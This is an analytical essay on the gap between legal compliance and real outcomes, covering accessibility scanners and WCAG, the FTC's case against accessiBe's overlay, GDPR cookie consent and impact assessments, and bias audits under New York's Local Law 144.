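The UK's Government Digital Service tested automated accessibility checkers on what it called the world's least accessible web page. Its staff had filled the page with 143 barriers, such as blank links and flashing content without a warning. *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017) reports that ten tools, even combined, missed 42 of the barriers (29%), including the use of colour alone to mark links.

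By April 2018, GDS had results for 13 tools on 142 barriers. Individual tools found between 13% and 40% of the barriers outright, according to *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* (2018). Some tools also flagged possible barriers for a person to check, and counting these prompts raised the highest score to 50%. FAE, the tool with that score, found only 28% without prompts, so a developer who ignored them would have missed over two-fifths of the barriers counted in its score.

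GDS's page was artificial, and readers disagreed about which way this skewed the results. Wilco Fiers, who was helping to write W3C's rules for accessibility testing, commented that tools aren't designed for such pages. Another commenter, Steve Green, thought the scores were too high because the page lacked date pickers and other complex components, which cause many real barriers and which scanners handle badly.

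Later tests produced lower figures:

- In 2023, the consultancy behind Equal Entry's *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility* planted 104 issues on a site and ran six scanners. They found between 3.8% and 10.6%. The best scanner found 11 issues and raised two false alarms, while the worst found four and raised 474.
- Roselli (2023), in *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, found almost seven and a half times as many issues by hand as the best free tool did. Nobody checked Roselli's own review, which may have been too strict.

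Pool (2023) compared nine accessibility testing tools and concluded that they differ substantially in the issues they report. Running several together finds more issues, but someone then has to sort through all the reports.

People often repeat the figure of 30% to 40%, which appears in the Department for Education's guidance. In a draft of the same guidance, *Testing by different access needs*, an editor asks where the figure came from and whether it is still appropriate. It may come from the GDS test, where the better scores were close to it, but it isn't a general rule.

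Any estimate of the percentage of accessibility problems a checklist can test for depends on what researchers count. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, low-contrast text accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors detected on the average page. A scanner that measures contrast will therefore look much more thorough if researchers count every faulty piece of text than if they count kinds of barrier. In a count by criterion, *a tools errand* (2025) lists six of the 55 criteria at Levels A and AA as automated and the other 49 as partially automated.

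These tests may also understate what software can do now. AI models can compare a picture with its alt text, so a scanner that used one might catch "council calendar", but none of the tests measured this.

### What blind users struggled with

A page that passed every human and automated check could still be difficult to use. In *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, Power, Freire and colleagues (2012) asked 32 blind people to do ordinary tasks, such as booking concert tickets or finding council tax information, on 16 websites. Ten people tried each site, thinking aloud as they worked. Participants had 1,383 problems, and for each one the researchers checked whether a WCAG 2.0 criterion clearly addressed it and, if so, whether the page met that criterion. The numbers in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

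| Type of problem | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion clearly covered it | 49.6% | 686 |
| A criterion covered it, but the page didn't meet the criterion | 42.0% | 581 |
| The page met the criterion, but the user still had the problem | 8.4% | 116 |

Many of the problems that WCAG didn't cover were about finding things. Some people followed a link to a museum object and couldn't find out which room it was in. Others found what they wanted, but in a place they hadn't expected. These two kinds of problem made up 13.5% of the total, and WCAG covered none of them.

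The 116 cases in the last row are more troubling for anyone who relies on the list, because the developers had followed it. In 41 of them, users couldn't tell where a link led, although the page met the criterion on link purpose. In another 16, the site provided a written description of a video, which Level A accepts, but users wanted a spoken one.

A missing room number is a nuisance for everybody, so arguably it isn't an accessibility problem. The study had no sighted comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 1,383 problems were specific to blind people. Power and colleagues reply that WCAG already covers some general usability problems, and that in earlier research blind people rated the problems they shared with sighted people as more severe. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is to make the web usable for disabled people, but a law against discrimination may have a narrower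 aim.

The study also found no statistically significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that didn't. The researchers could find only two sites that reached Level AA or higher, so they compared seven sites that met at least Level A, or missed it by one error, with the other nine. By the paper's figures, the seven averaged 59 problems and the nine averaged 108. That is a large gap, but 16 sites are too few to tell with confidence whether conformance helps. When the researchers left out one extreme site, they did find that users had more problems on sites that broke more criteria.

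Older research supports the finding that the guidelines cover about half of users' problems. In 2004, Britain's Disability Rights Commission had people with various disabilities attempt 913 tasks on 100 websites, and the first version of WCAG did not cover 45% of the problems they reported. W3C has added criteria since both studies, including some for mobile devices, so coverage may have improved.

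### Why the two losses compound

A scanner checks for only some of the barriers that WCAG describes, and WCAG describes only some of users' problems. A clean scan is therefore no evidence about the museum's missing room number, and only weak evidence that the alt text is good. In the terms of the measurement debate, the scan has poor construct validity as a measure of accessibility.

Multiplying the 40% of barriers that the best tool found in the GDS test by the 50.4% of users' problems that WCAG covers gives about 20%, which isn't a reliable estimate of the share of users' problems a scan would catch. The 40% comes from faults that GDS staff invented, and the 50.4% from problems that blind people met on real websites. Among 100 real problems, 50 might have a relevant criterion. A scanner could find perhaps 40 of those 50 if most were missing labels, but it might find only five if most were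 vague links.

Multiplying would also count some of the loss twice. GDS planted some barriers that Level AA doesn't forbid, such as long passages in italics and a lack of plain language, so the tools' scores in that test already reflect some of the gap between the guidelines and people's needs. To get a proper combined figure, researchers would have to scan pages that disabled people had tried to use and match the scanner's findings to the problems those people had.

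### Most websites fail the easy part

Most websites fail their scans, so these limits matter less than they otherwise would. WebAIM's annual survey uses its own scanner, WAVE, and reports only errors that are very likely to be WCAG failures. In the 2026 edition, 95.9% of the million home pages had at least one such error, up from 94.8% the year before, according to yearly figures collected by the web designer Matthias Ott. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1.

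The 95.9% failure rate makes the typical page look worse than it is, because a page with one faint caption fails just as a page with 200 errors does. In 2025, almost a quarter of the pages had five errors or fewer. Most of the errors are also simple. Six types, including low contrast, missing alt text and unlabelled form fields, made up 96% of those detected in 2025. Running a free scanner and fixing what it finds would be real progress for a site with these errors.

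The survey can't show whether the European Accessibility Act is working, because it covers websites worldwide and WebAIM ran the 2026 scan only eight months after the Act took effect. In 2025, .gov home pages, which belong to American public bodies, averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 49.8 for .com, which hints that legal duties help. But government pages may also be simpler and carry fewer advertisements, and pages with advertisements tend to have more errors.

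### The accessiBe case

Website owners who feared a lawsuit could buy accessWidget, an overlay sold by the company accessiBe. An overlay is code that alters a website's pages in each visitor's browser. The company advertised that accessWidget used AI and could make any website comply with WCAG, which would have spared owners the work of repairing their own pages.

In January 2025, the FTC alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsupported. It said the widget had failed to make basic components such as menus, headings, tables and images meet WCAG. It also accused accessiBe of presenting articles and reviews as independent without disclosing its connections to their authors.

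The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's final order, in April 2025, required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website conform to WCAG or keep it conforming.

Critics of checklists can fairly say that a legal standard helped create the market for accessiBe's product. But WCAG also made the FTC's case possible, because it specifies what a menu or an image needs. If accessiBe had promised only to make websites "welcoming to everyone", the FTC would have found it much harder to prove the promise false.

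### What disabled people gain from testable criteria

The ADA covered websites long before the 2024 rule. *Now There's a Lawsuit* (2026), a disability lawyer's log of the dispute over the delay, dates official recognition of this to 1996. But without a technical standard, a blind resident who complained about a council's website first had to argue about what "accessible" meant. Once the rule applies, she can point to an unlabelled field on the council's form and name the criterion it breaks. Individuals can sue under Title II and win a court order and their legal fees.

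The Department of Justice gave this risk of lawsuits as one reason for the delay. It also cited an association of schools that feared the original deadlines would lead to "rapid, procedural box-checking". That fear is plausible, since a school short of staff will probably fix only what its scanner reports. The National Federation of the Blind still wanted the original dates, even though its members would be among the people affected by any box-checking.

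W3C warns in WCAG that even Level AAA pages won't be accessible to people with every type or combination of disability, and WebAIM says that a page without detected errors may still be inaccessible. Site owners and vendors are usually the ones who mistake a clean scan for proof of WCAG conformance, or conformance for proof that disabled people can use the site.

Power and colleagues would go further and base web design on broad principles drawn from research with disabled users. This might have helped the museum visitors, but a principle such as "put information where people expect it" would be hard to enforce in court. Testing with users can find some of the problems the criteria miss without replacing them, and GDS recommends it alongside scans and manual checks. It needn't be expensive. Power and colleagues paid their participants £15 an hour, and at that rate a council could have five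 blind residents try its website for three hours each for £225, plus staff time and repairs.

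## Whether GDPR compliance changed how data is used

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest precedent for the AI Act. Since May 2018, it has applied to most organisations that handle information about identifiable people in the EU. It combines broad duties with risk assessments, records and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its effects vary widely between duties. Many websites responded to the duty to get consent with banners that broke the law, and few researchers have measured what the risk assessments and records achieve. But companies in the EU stored less data and, for a while, shared it with fewer outside firms.

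### From "freely given" to a button

A website needs a visitor's consent before it places non-essential cookies on her device, such as the small files advertisers use to recognise her across sites. That rule comes from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive, but the GDPR defines consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes the design rules that regulators and courts have drawn from these words. The last column shows how much of each rule software can check.

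| Legal term | Design rule | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Refusing is as easy as accepting | The number of clicks |
| Specific | Visitors can accept or refuse each purpose | Whether the switches exist, but not whether the purposes are precise |
| Informed | The banner names every company that will use the data and explains why | Whether there is a list, but not whether anyone understands it |
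| Unambiguous | The visitor does something to agree | Whether boxes start ticked, or the site counts scrolling as a yes |

In September 2019, the researchers ran such software on the UK's 10,000 most visited websites. It could read the banners on 680 of them, all supplied by five leading companies. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent. More than half ticked optional boxes in advance, and only 12.6% made refusing as easy as accepting. 11.8% passed all three tests. The true compliance rate was probably lower, because the software couldn't check a banner's wording or the colour of its buttons.

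These designs are profitable because they get more people to consent. The researchers also gave 40 people a browser extension that showed them different banners during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants were mostly students living in the United States, so the figure may not hold for Europeans who see banners every day.

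Even a lawful banner with a reject button rarely produces the "specific" and "informed" consent that the GDPR describes. In the same experiment, people accepted a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers (1.3%). In almost all the others, they accepted everything, refused everything or left the settings as they were. The websites in the 2019 survey that listed their partners named a median of 315 companies, whose descriptions would have taken about half an hour to read.

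Banners have improved since then. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) is based on replaying archived copies of websites from 30 European countries. Among 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. The archives missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Most sites still failed the test in 2024, even though it counted a reject option on any page of the banner and was therefore looser than the one in the 2019 survey.

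Meeting minimum conditions can easily be reported as full compliance. *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025), an article from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites a newer study by Nouwens and others as showing that fewer than 15% of leading European websites have "fully GDPR-compliant" banners. According to Dimova and colleagues, the study found that 15% were *minimally* compliant.

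### The signal behind the banner

Clicking "reject" achieves nothing unless the website passes the choice on. Many sites do this through the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard written by IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's trade body. It works in four steps:

1. The banner records which purposes and companies the visitor has accepted.
2. Software encodes her choices as a line of characters called the TC String.
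3. The site sends the string to advertising companies, which often bid for the space on her screen in an automatic auction.
4. Each company reads the string and is supposed to use her data only as she allowed.

In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) compared these strings with what visitors had done. Of 1,426 websites using the framework, 141 registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and another 27 registered it after the visitor had explicitly refused. (An early version of the paper, which Nouwens and colleagues cite, gave higher figures.) To an auditor who only clicked through the banners, the reject button on those 27 sites would have seemed to work. In closer tests of 560 sites, 54% had at least one violation.

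In February 2022, the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 over the framework and gave it two months to produce a plan for complying with the GDPR. IAB Europe appealed, and in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the TC String can be personal data and that IAB Europe can share responsibility for it. In May 2025, the Market Court, a Brussels appeal court, applied that ruling and confirmed the fine, according to the authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025).

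Both sides welcomed the result. The court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds, which IAB Europe (2025) emphasised. The court also held that the trade body wasn't jointly responsible for what advertisers later did with the data. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that the ruling covers version 2.0 of the framework, but the industry had already moved to 2.2. Still, the case established that an organisation that writes an industry's compliance standard can be legally responsible for part of how that standard works.

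### Records and impact assessments

Most of the GDPR's paperwork is invisible to the public. Article 30 requires organisations to keep a record of how they process personal data. An employer that uses the CV company's software might write:

- Purpose: shortlisting applicants
- Data: CVs and scores
- Recipient: the software vendor
- Deletion: six months after the job is filled

An employer's record of how it uses data gives a regulator a place to start asking questions, but the record could be accurate even if the employer should never have begun using the data that way.

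A data protection impact assessment is more demanding. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry one out before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned and say what it will do about them. If the risk would remain high, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The employer would probably need an assessment for the CV software. Before signing the contract, it can still choose another product, but afterwards it has a strong incentive to conclude that the risks are acceptable.

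Some organisations have left the assessment too late or avoided its main question. In July 2020, the British government admitted that it had launched NHS Test and Trace, England's Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, without the required assessment. A month later, in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal examined an assessment of live facial recognition that the police had carried out under a similar British rule. The court found the assessment deficient because it wrongly assumed that the technology didn't infringe the right to privacy. The judges evaluated the document's reasoning, whereas Edelman found that American judges were increasingly satisfied by the mere existence of an employer's procedures.

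An assessment can also change a product. In 2018, the Dutch justice ministry commissioned an assessment of Microsoft Office, which ran on about 300,000 government computers. It found that the software was sending Microsoft large amounts of diagnostic data about how people used it. Microsoft changed its contract terms and gave administrators more control over the data, and a follow-up in 2019 found no remaining high risks in the desktop version. The assessors were working for a customer large enough that Microsoft wanted to keep it. A small employer that assessed the CV software would have much less influence.

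Nobody knows which of these outcomes is typical. *Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (2024), a review by Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, found 45 studies of such assessments in practice. Only four were quantitative, and the review concluded that evidence of effectiveness was still scarce. Interviews with privacy staff, such as Waldman's or Bamberger and Mulligan's, can't show how often an assessment changes a design.

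Developers may also misunderstand the duty before they see any assessment. Hadar, Hasson and colleagues (2018) interviewed 27 developers for *Privacy by designers* and found that they tended to think of privacy as data security. A developer with that view will encrypt a database of CVs but may not ask whether the company needs to keep them.

*Share First, Ask Later (or Never?)* (Nguyen, Backes and colleagues, 2021) found that 24,838 of the 86,163 Android apps tested (29%) sent personal data to outside companies without first getting explicit consent. Some of the developers the researchers contacted hadn't realised that the data counted as personal or that code from an advertising company was sending it. A short instruction, such as "don't load the advertising code until the user agrees", might have helped them more than the GDPR's definition of consent.

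### Companies did use less data

The best evidence that the GDPR changed behaviour is *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), in which the economists Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms in the EU with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than they otherwise would have. The American comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study. However, some firms may have moved data elsewhere, and the study measured the volume of data, not harm to the people it described.

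Tracking on websites also fell, at least at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors whose technology they used, for example to show ads or count visitors. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the number of vendors that sites used for EU visitors fell by 15%. The overall number had recovered by the end of 2018. The fall lasted only among advertising vendors, the group regulators scrutinized most closely.

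Tracking remained common even after the early reduction. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 2,000 popular websites by Sanchez-Rola and others, which found that after the GDPR, 90% still used cookies that could identify individual visitors.

When people had a real choice about tracking, some refused it. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied a company that collects data from online travel sites. Under GDPR, the number of consumers it could observe fell by 12.5%, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. This is probably because privacy-conscious people used to delete their cookies, which made them look like new visitors each time. Once they could refuse tracking outright, they disappeared from the data, and the people who remained were easier to follow and worth more to advertisers.

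The law also seems to have helped the largest companies. When websites dropped vendors, they tended to keep the biggest ones, especially Google's and Facebook's, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17% in the first week. That increase had also faded by the end of 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimate that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have depended on careless use of data, in which case their departure was partly what the law intended. But some small developers may have left because they couldn't afford to work out what the law required.

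### Whether the weak point was enforcement

Perhaps regulators had translated the consent duty well enough, and websites ignored the result because they expected no punishment. Doing so would be tempting because consent brings in advertising money. Suppose a news site asks 10 million visitors a year for consent, and each yes earns it an extra cent in advertising. If hiding the reject button raised consent by 22 percentage points, as it did in the experiment, the site would gain 2.2 million more consents a year. The visitor and advertising figures are invented.

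gain from hiding the button = 10,000,000 × 0.22 × €0.01 = €22,000 a year

If the fine is €200,000, the site profits from hiding the button unless its chance of being fined is above 11% a year. Bruegel describes many data protection authorities as chronically short of resources, so most sites could reasonably expect a much lower risk.

France is a useful test because the guidance and the fines came at different times. The French authority, CNIL, issued recommendations on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply. Dimova and colleagues saw no jump in reject buttons after either date. At the end of 2021, CNIL fined Google and Facebook a total of €210 million for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. The researchers reported that compliant French sites increased by 16% by March 2022 and by a further 22% by September. Google also changed its banner across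 the EU.

Threats from campaigners had a similar effect. In May 2021, the Austrian privacy group noyb sent complaints to 500 websites that used banners from OneTrust, a large supplier. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed their problems. The group could check so many sites because anyone can see whether a banner has a reject button.

The comparison between countries is less clear. Reject buttons were more common where authorities had handled more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42), but the link with published guidance was stronger (0.62). Clear instructions may matter as much as fines, or authorities that publish guidance may work in countries where companies already take privacy more seriously. Denmark had the highest share of sites with a reject option in 2024 (61%). It had early guidance and 15 cases, but no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43% with neither cases nor guidance. Toubiana,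 one of the paper's authors, works for CNIL, whose fines appear effective in the study.

Better enforcement wouldn't have solved everything, because regulators disagreed about what to enforce. Italy's guidelines, for example, discouraged giving refusal the same prominence as acceptance. A document from EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, contains a more basic objection, that policing banner design doesn't address the tracking itself. A website could add a perfect reject button and still recognise visitors without cookies by their browser settings, a technique known as fingerprinting.

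Weak enforcement better explains why so many sites ignored a rule as simple as the one on reject buttons, but not why almost nobody in the experiment made a specific choice when the banner allowed one. The AI Act's supervisors will also have a harder job than noyb did, because an outsider can see which buttons a banner has but not how CV software treats foreign degrees.

### What the EU's reforms concede

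The EU is now changing its rules on both paperwork and cookie banners. The paperwork reform is part of Omnibus IV, a package the Commission proposed in May 2025. Firms with fewer than 1,000 employees and limited turnover or assets would no longer have to keep records of their data processing unless the processing is likely to create a high risk. Member states' representatives confirmed a compromise in June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Omnibus IV*), and Parliament adopted the measure in late November (Le Monde Informatique, *RGPD : le registre allégé*, 2026). The reform implies that, for smaller companies, records of low-risk processing are not worth their cost.

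It may not save them much work. Roccia argues in *A view from Brussels* that companies will still have to decide whether their processing is high-risk, and that many will keep records anyway because they need to know what data they hold. The employer with the CV software would probably still have to keep its record.

The Commission went further on banners in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, which was separate from the proposal that delayed the AI Act. People would set their preferences once in their browser, and most websites would have to obey them. Refusing would take one click, and a site couldn't ask again for six months. Some low-risk uses of cookies would need no consent at all. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Commission wanted to "limit consent fatigue". The browser setting is also an implicit admission that asking people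 on every website hasn't given them real control. The proposal would also introduce a common EU template for impact assessments, which should help small firms but could make the assessments easier to fill in without much thought.

Member states rejected the browser setting in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026. Their text keeps the ePrivacy Directive's rules and lists six purposes that need no consent, including measuring a site's audience. It also cuts to four months the time a site must wait before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany and France had opposed the browser setting because they feared it would harm European businesses, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The campaign group noyb had already criticised a June version of the text, accusing governments that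 want to cut red tape of protecting the cookie banner.

None of the banner changes are law yet. Parliament has received more than 1,000 amendments and expects to settle its position in February 2027. It must then negotiate a final text with the member states.

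## What New York's bias audits of hiring software show

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires some employers to publish figures on how their hiring software treats different groups of applicants. The law specifies the calculation, whereas the AI Act asks for "appropriate" accuracy, so less of what lawmakers intended should be lost when engineers apply it. But most of the employers researchers have checked published no figures, and those that did often revealed little about their own hiring.

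### Which tools the law covers

The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, added detailed rules in 2023. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), an employer that uses such a tool to screen people for a job or promotion has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
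- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it started using the tool.
- It must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance, including which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

The vendor that built the tool has none of these duties, although it can arrange an audit for its customers to use. An employer can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

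The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process. Under DCWP's rule, employers don't have to provide one, so an applicant who asks may still have to choose between accepting the software and not applying.

The law covers software that uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's rule limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law applies if a score counts for 40% of a decision and two other criteria count for 30% each, but not if the score and an interview count for 50% each.

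Suppose an employer uses the CV company's software to rank 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 30 applications. The employer's lawyer could argue that the recruiter gives the ranking no more weight than experience or education. A rejected applicant could reply that the employer judged the other 370 people by the ranking alone. The employer is the first to decide which description is right.

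The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion, so it wouldn't cover software that searches a database for outside candidates to contact, as Jobindex's does. The audits look only at sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability. An auditor could miss a penalty for foreign degrees unless it showed up as a racial or ethnic difference.

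### Calculating an impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through:

impact ratio for women = (40 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.8

Auditors make this comparison for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the fourteen combinations of the two. The combinations can show differences that don't appear in the simpler tables. In one of the rule's worked examples, women have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial or ethnic group is below 0.84, but Native American women are at 0.79. However, only 17 Native American women applied in the example and seven were selected, so selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

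Because small groups give unreliable results, auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. But a percentage is a poor guide to reliability. In the rule's second example, which has 168 applicants, a group of four is too large to leave out under this provision, while in a data set of a million, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. DCWP's guidance says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". In the second example, which concerns a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking the law, though doing so might break other discrimination laws.

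Even a program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 if enough people applied, so the ratio is a poor measure of whether a program assesses applicants fairly. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, add that the ratio covers only one stage of hiring and doesn't show who got a job offer after the interviews. Both work for Eticas, which sells bias audits.

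### Scores above the median

Many tools score each applicant, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median and compares those shares. This tests what would happen if the employer accepted about half of all applicants, which few employers do.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The employer shortlists the top 20, of whom 16 are men and four are women.

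| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 |
| On the shortlist | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.25 |

The published audit would show perfect equality, although a man was four times as likely as a woman to make the shortlist.

The median test can miss a difference in pass rates when one group's scores are more spread out. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, give an example in which two groups both average 50. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 14 in the first group and 6 in the second, about 24% of the first group and 5% of the second will score above 60. With a cut-off of 40, a larger share of the second group passes. The median test gives 1.0 whichever cut-off the employer uses.

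The researchers, who work for the audit firm Holistic AI, also examined the scores of 77,460 real job applicants. A recruitment company had trained ten models and counted any score of 50 or more as a success. The researchers checked each model for bias by gender and by ethnicity, a total of 20 comparisons. In three of them, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8 under the company's actual cut-off, but no group did under the median test.

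They propose averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is above 0.8. Either method would detect the shortlist problem more often than using the median as the cut-off does. An employer that always interviews the top 5% would learn more from the ratio at that cut-off.

### How 0.8 came to look like a legal limit

The 0.8 figure comes from 1978 federal guidelines, under which enforcement agencies would generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Regulators with limited resources used this four-fifths rule as a rough guide.

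Courts ask for more, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). A practice has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. The person suing needs statistical evidence, and the two sides may disagree about whom to compare. For firefighters' jobs in Brooklyn, for example, the right comparison might be the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. The employer can then argue that the practice is necessary for its business, and the case may depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

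Courts also give more weight to statistical significance, which takes the number of applicants into account. Suppose one tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 410 of 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 10,000. Another tool selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. Its ratio of 0.7 breaks the rule, although the gap could easily be due to chance.

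Watkins and colleagues trace the confusion to a 2015 computer science paper by Feldman and others, which turned the guideline into a formula and called it "disparate impact". The formula differed from the original in several ways:

- The guideline described evidence that agencies would generally accept; the formula became a definition.
- The guideline was about employment; the formula applied to any decision.
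- The guideline compared each group with the most selected one; the formula used the majority group, which may not be the same.

The 0.8 threshold then spread through fairness toolkits. Six of the seven that Watkins and colleagues examined suggested it, and the documentation for one described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", the federal agency for employment discrimination. Microsoft's toolkit, Fairlearn, suggested no threshold, so a data scientist who looked for one there took 0.8 from IBM's toolkit instead.

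In Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, judges gradually accept employers' version of the law. Here, engineers adopted a version of the law that judges hadn't accepted, so a company could pass the test in its own software and still lose in court.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers checked the results and contacted the employers, they had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

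The researchers couldn't say how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, might use it in a way that falls outside the law's definition, might have sent its notices by email, or might have hidden an unfavourable audit. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

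Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because publishing a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. The fines for using a tool unlawfully every day for a year would total at most about $547,500 (365 × $1,500), and a discrimination case could cost much more. Auditors told Groves and others, for a related study, that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

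The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. Many of the auditors thought that a large share of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would break the four-fifths rule. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but the auditors had seen results that the public hadn't.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*, spending hundreds of hours finding and analysing every audit they could from July 2023 to early November 2024. They counted each combination of tool and job separately and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race and ethnicity, or by race and ethnicity combined with sex, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

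This seems to contradict Wright and colleagues, who report that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. (By their own count, only nine of 386 were below it, which makes the share nearly 98%.) But they counted ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. A full audit has 23 ratios. Suppose that 53 of 100 audits each contain two low ones:

share of ratios that are low = (53 × 2) ÷ (100 × 23) = 106 ÷ 2,300 = 4.6%

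More than 95% of the ratios would then be above 0.8, even though over half the audits contained one below it. Each full audit also has three ratios that are automatically 1.0, because each table compares the group with the highest selection rate with itself. The samples differed too, since Wright and colleagues had only 13 unique reports, all from the law's first months.

Neither figure shows how many tools discriminate. An audit with 23 ratios has many chances to produce a low one by luck, particularly when the groups are small.

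### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, the calculation excluded far more people than it included. DCWP doesn't allow auditors to infer the missing details the way Kaya and Bogers did from first names at Jobindex.

Suppose the earlier tool, which selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, also assessed 20 people of unknown sex, all of whom were women. If it rejected all 20, the selection rate for women was 40 ÷ 120, or 33%. If it selected all 20, the rate was 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. The men's rate is still 50%, so the true ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0.

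Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. The lower end was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. That share fell to 28% under a milder assumption, that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. In the example, ten of the 20 missing applicants would then be women, and the ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91.

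These percentages show how uncertain the published ratios are, but they aren't estimates of how many tools are biased. The missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group, and the lower end also assumes that the tool rejected all the missing people in that group. The researchers didn't think the milder assumption was realistic either.

Employers could easily remove some of the uncertainty by reporting how many of the unknown applicants got through, which they already know. If nine of the 20 did, and all 20 were women, the ratio would be (49 ÷ 120) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.82. The law only requires employers to report the number of unknown applicants, so readers usually can't do this calculation.

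### Whose data the auditors used

Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records. The rule sets no method for creating test data. In at least one audit, the scores came from a random number generator. Large groups with random scores will have similar results whatever the hiring software does, so the audit provided no information about the tool. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

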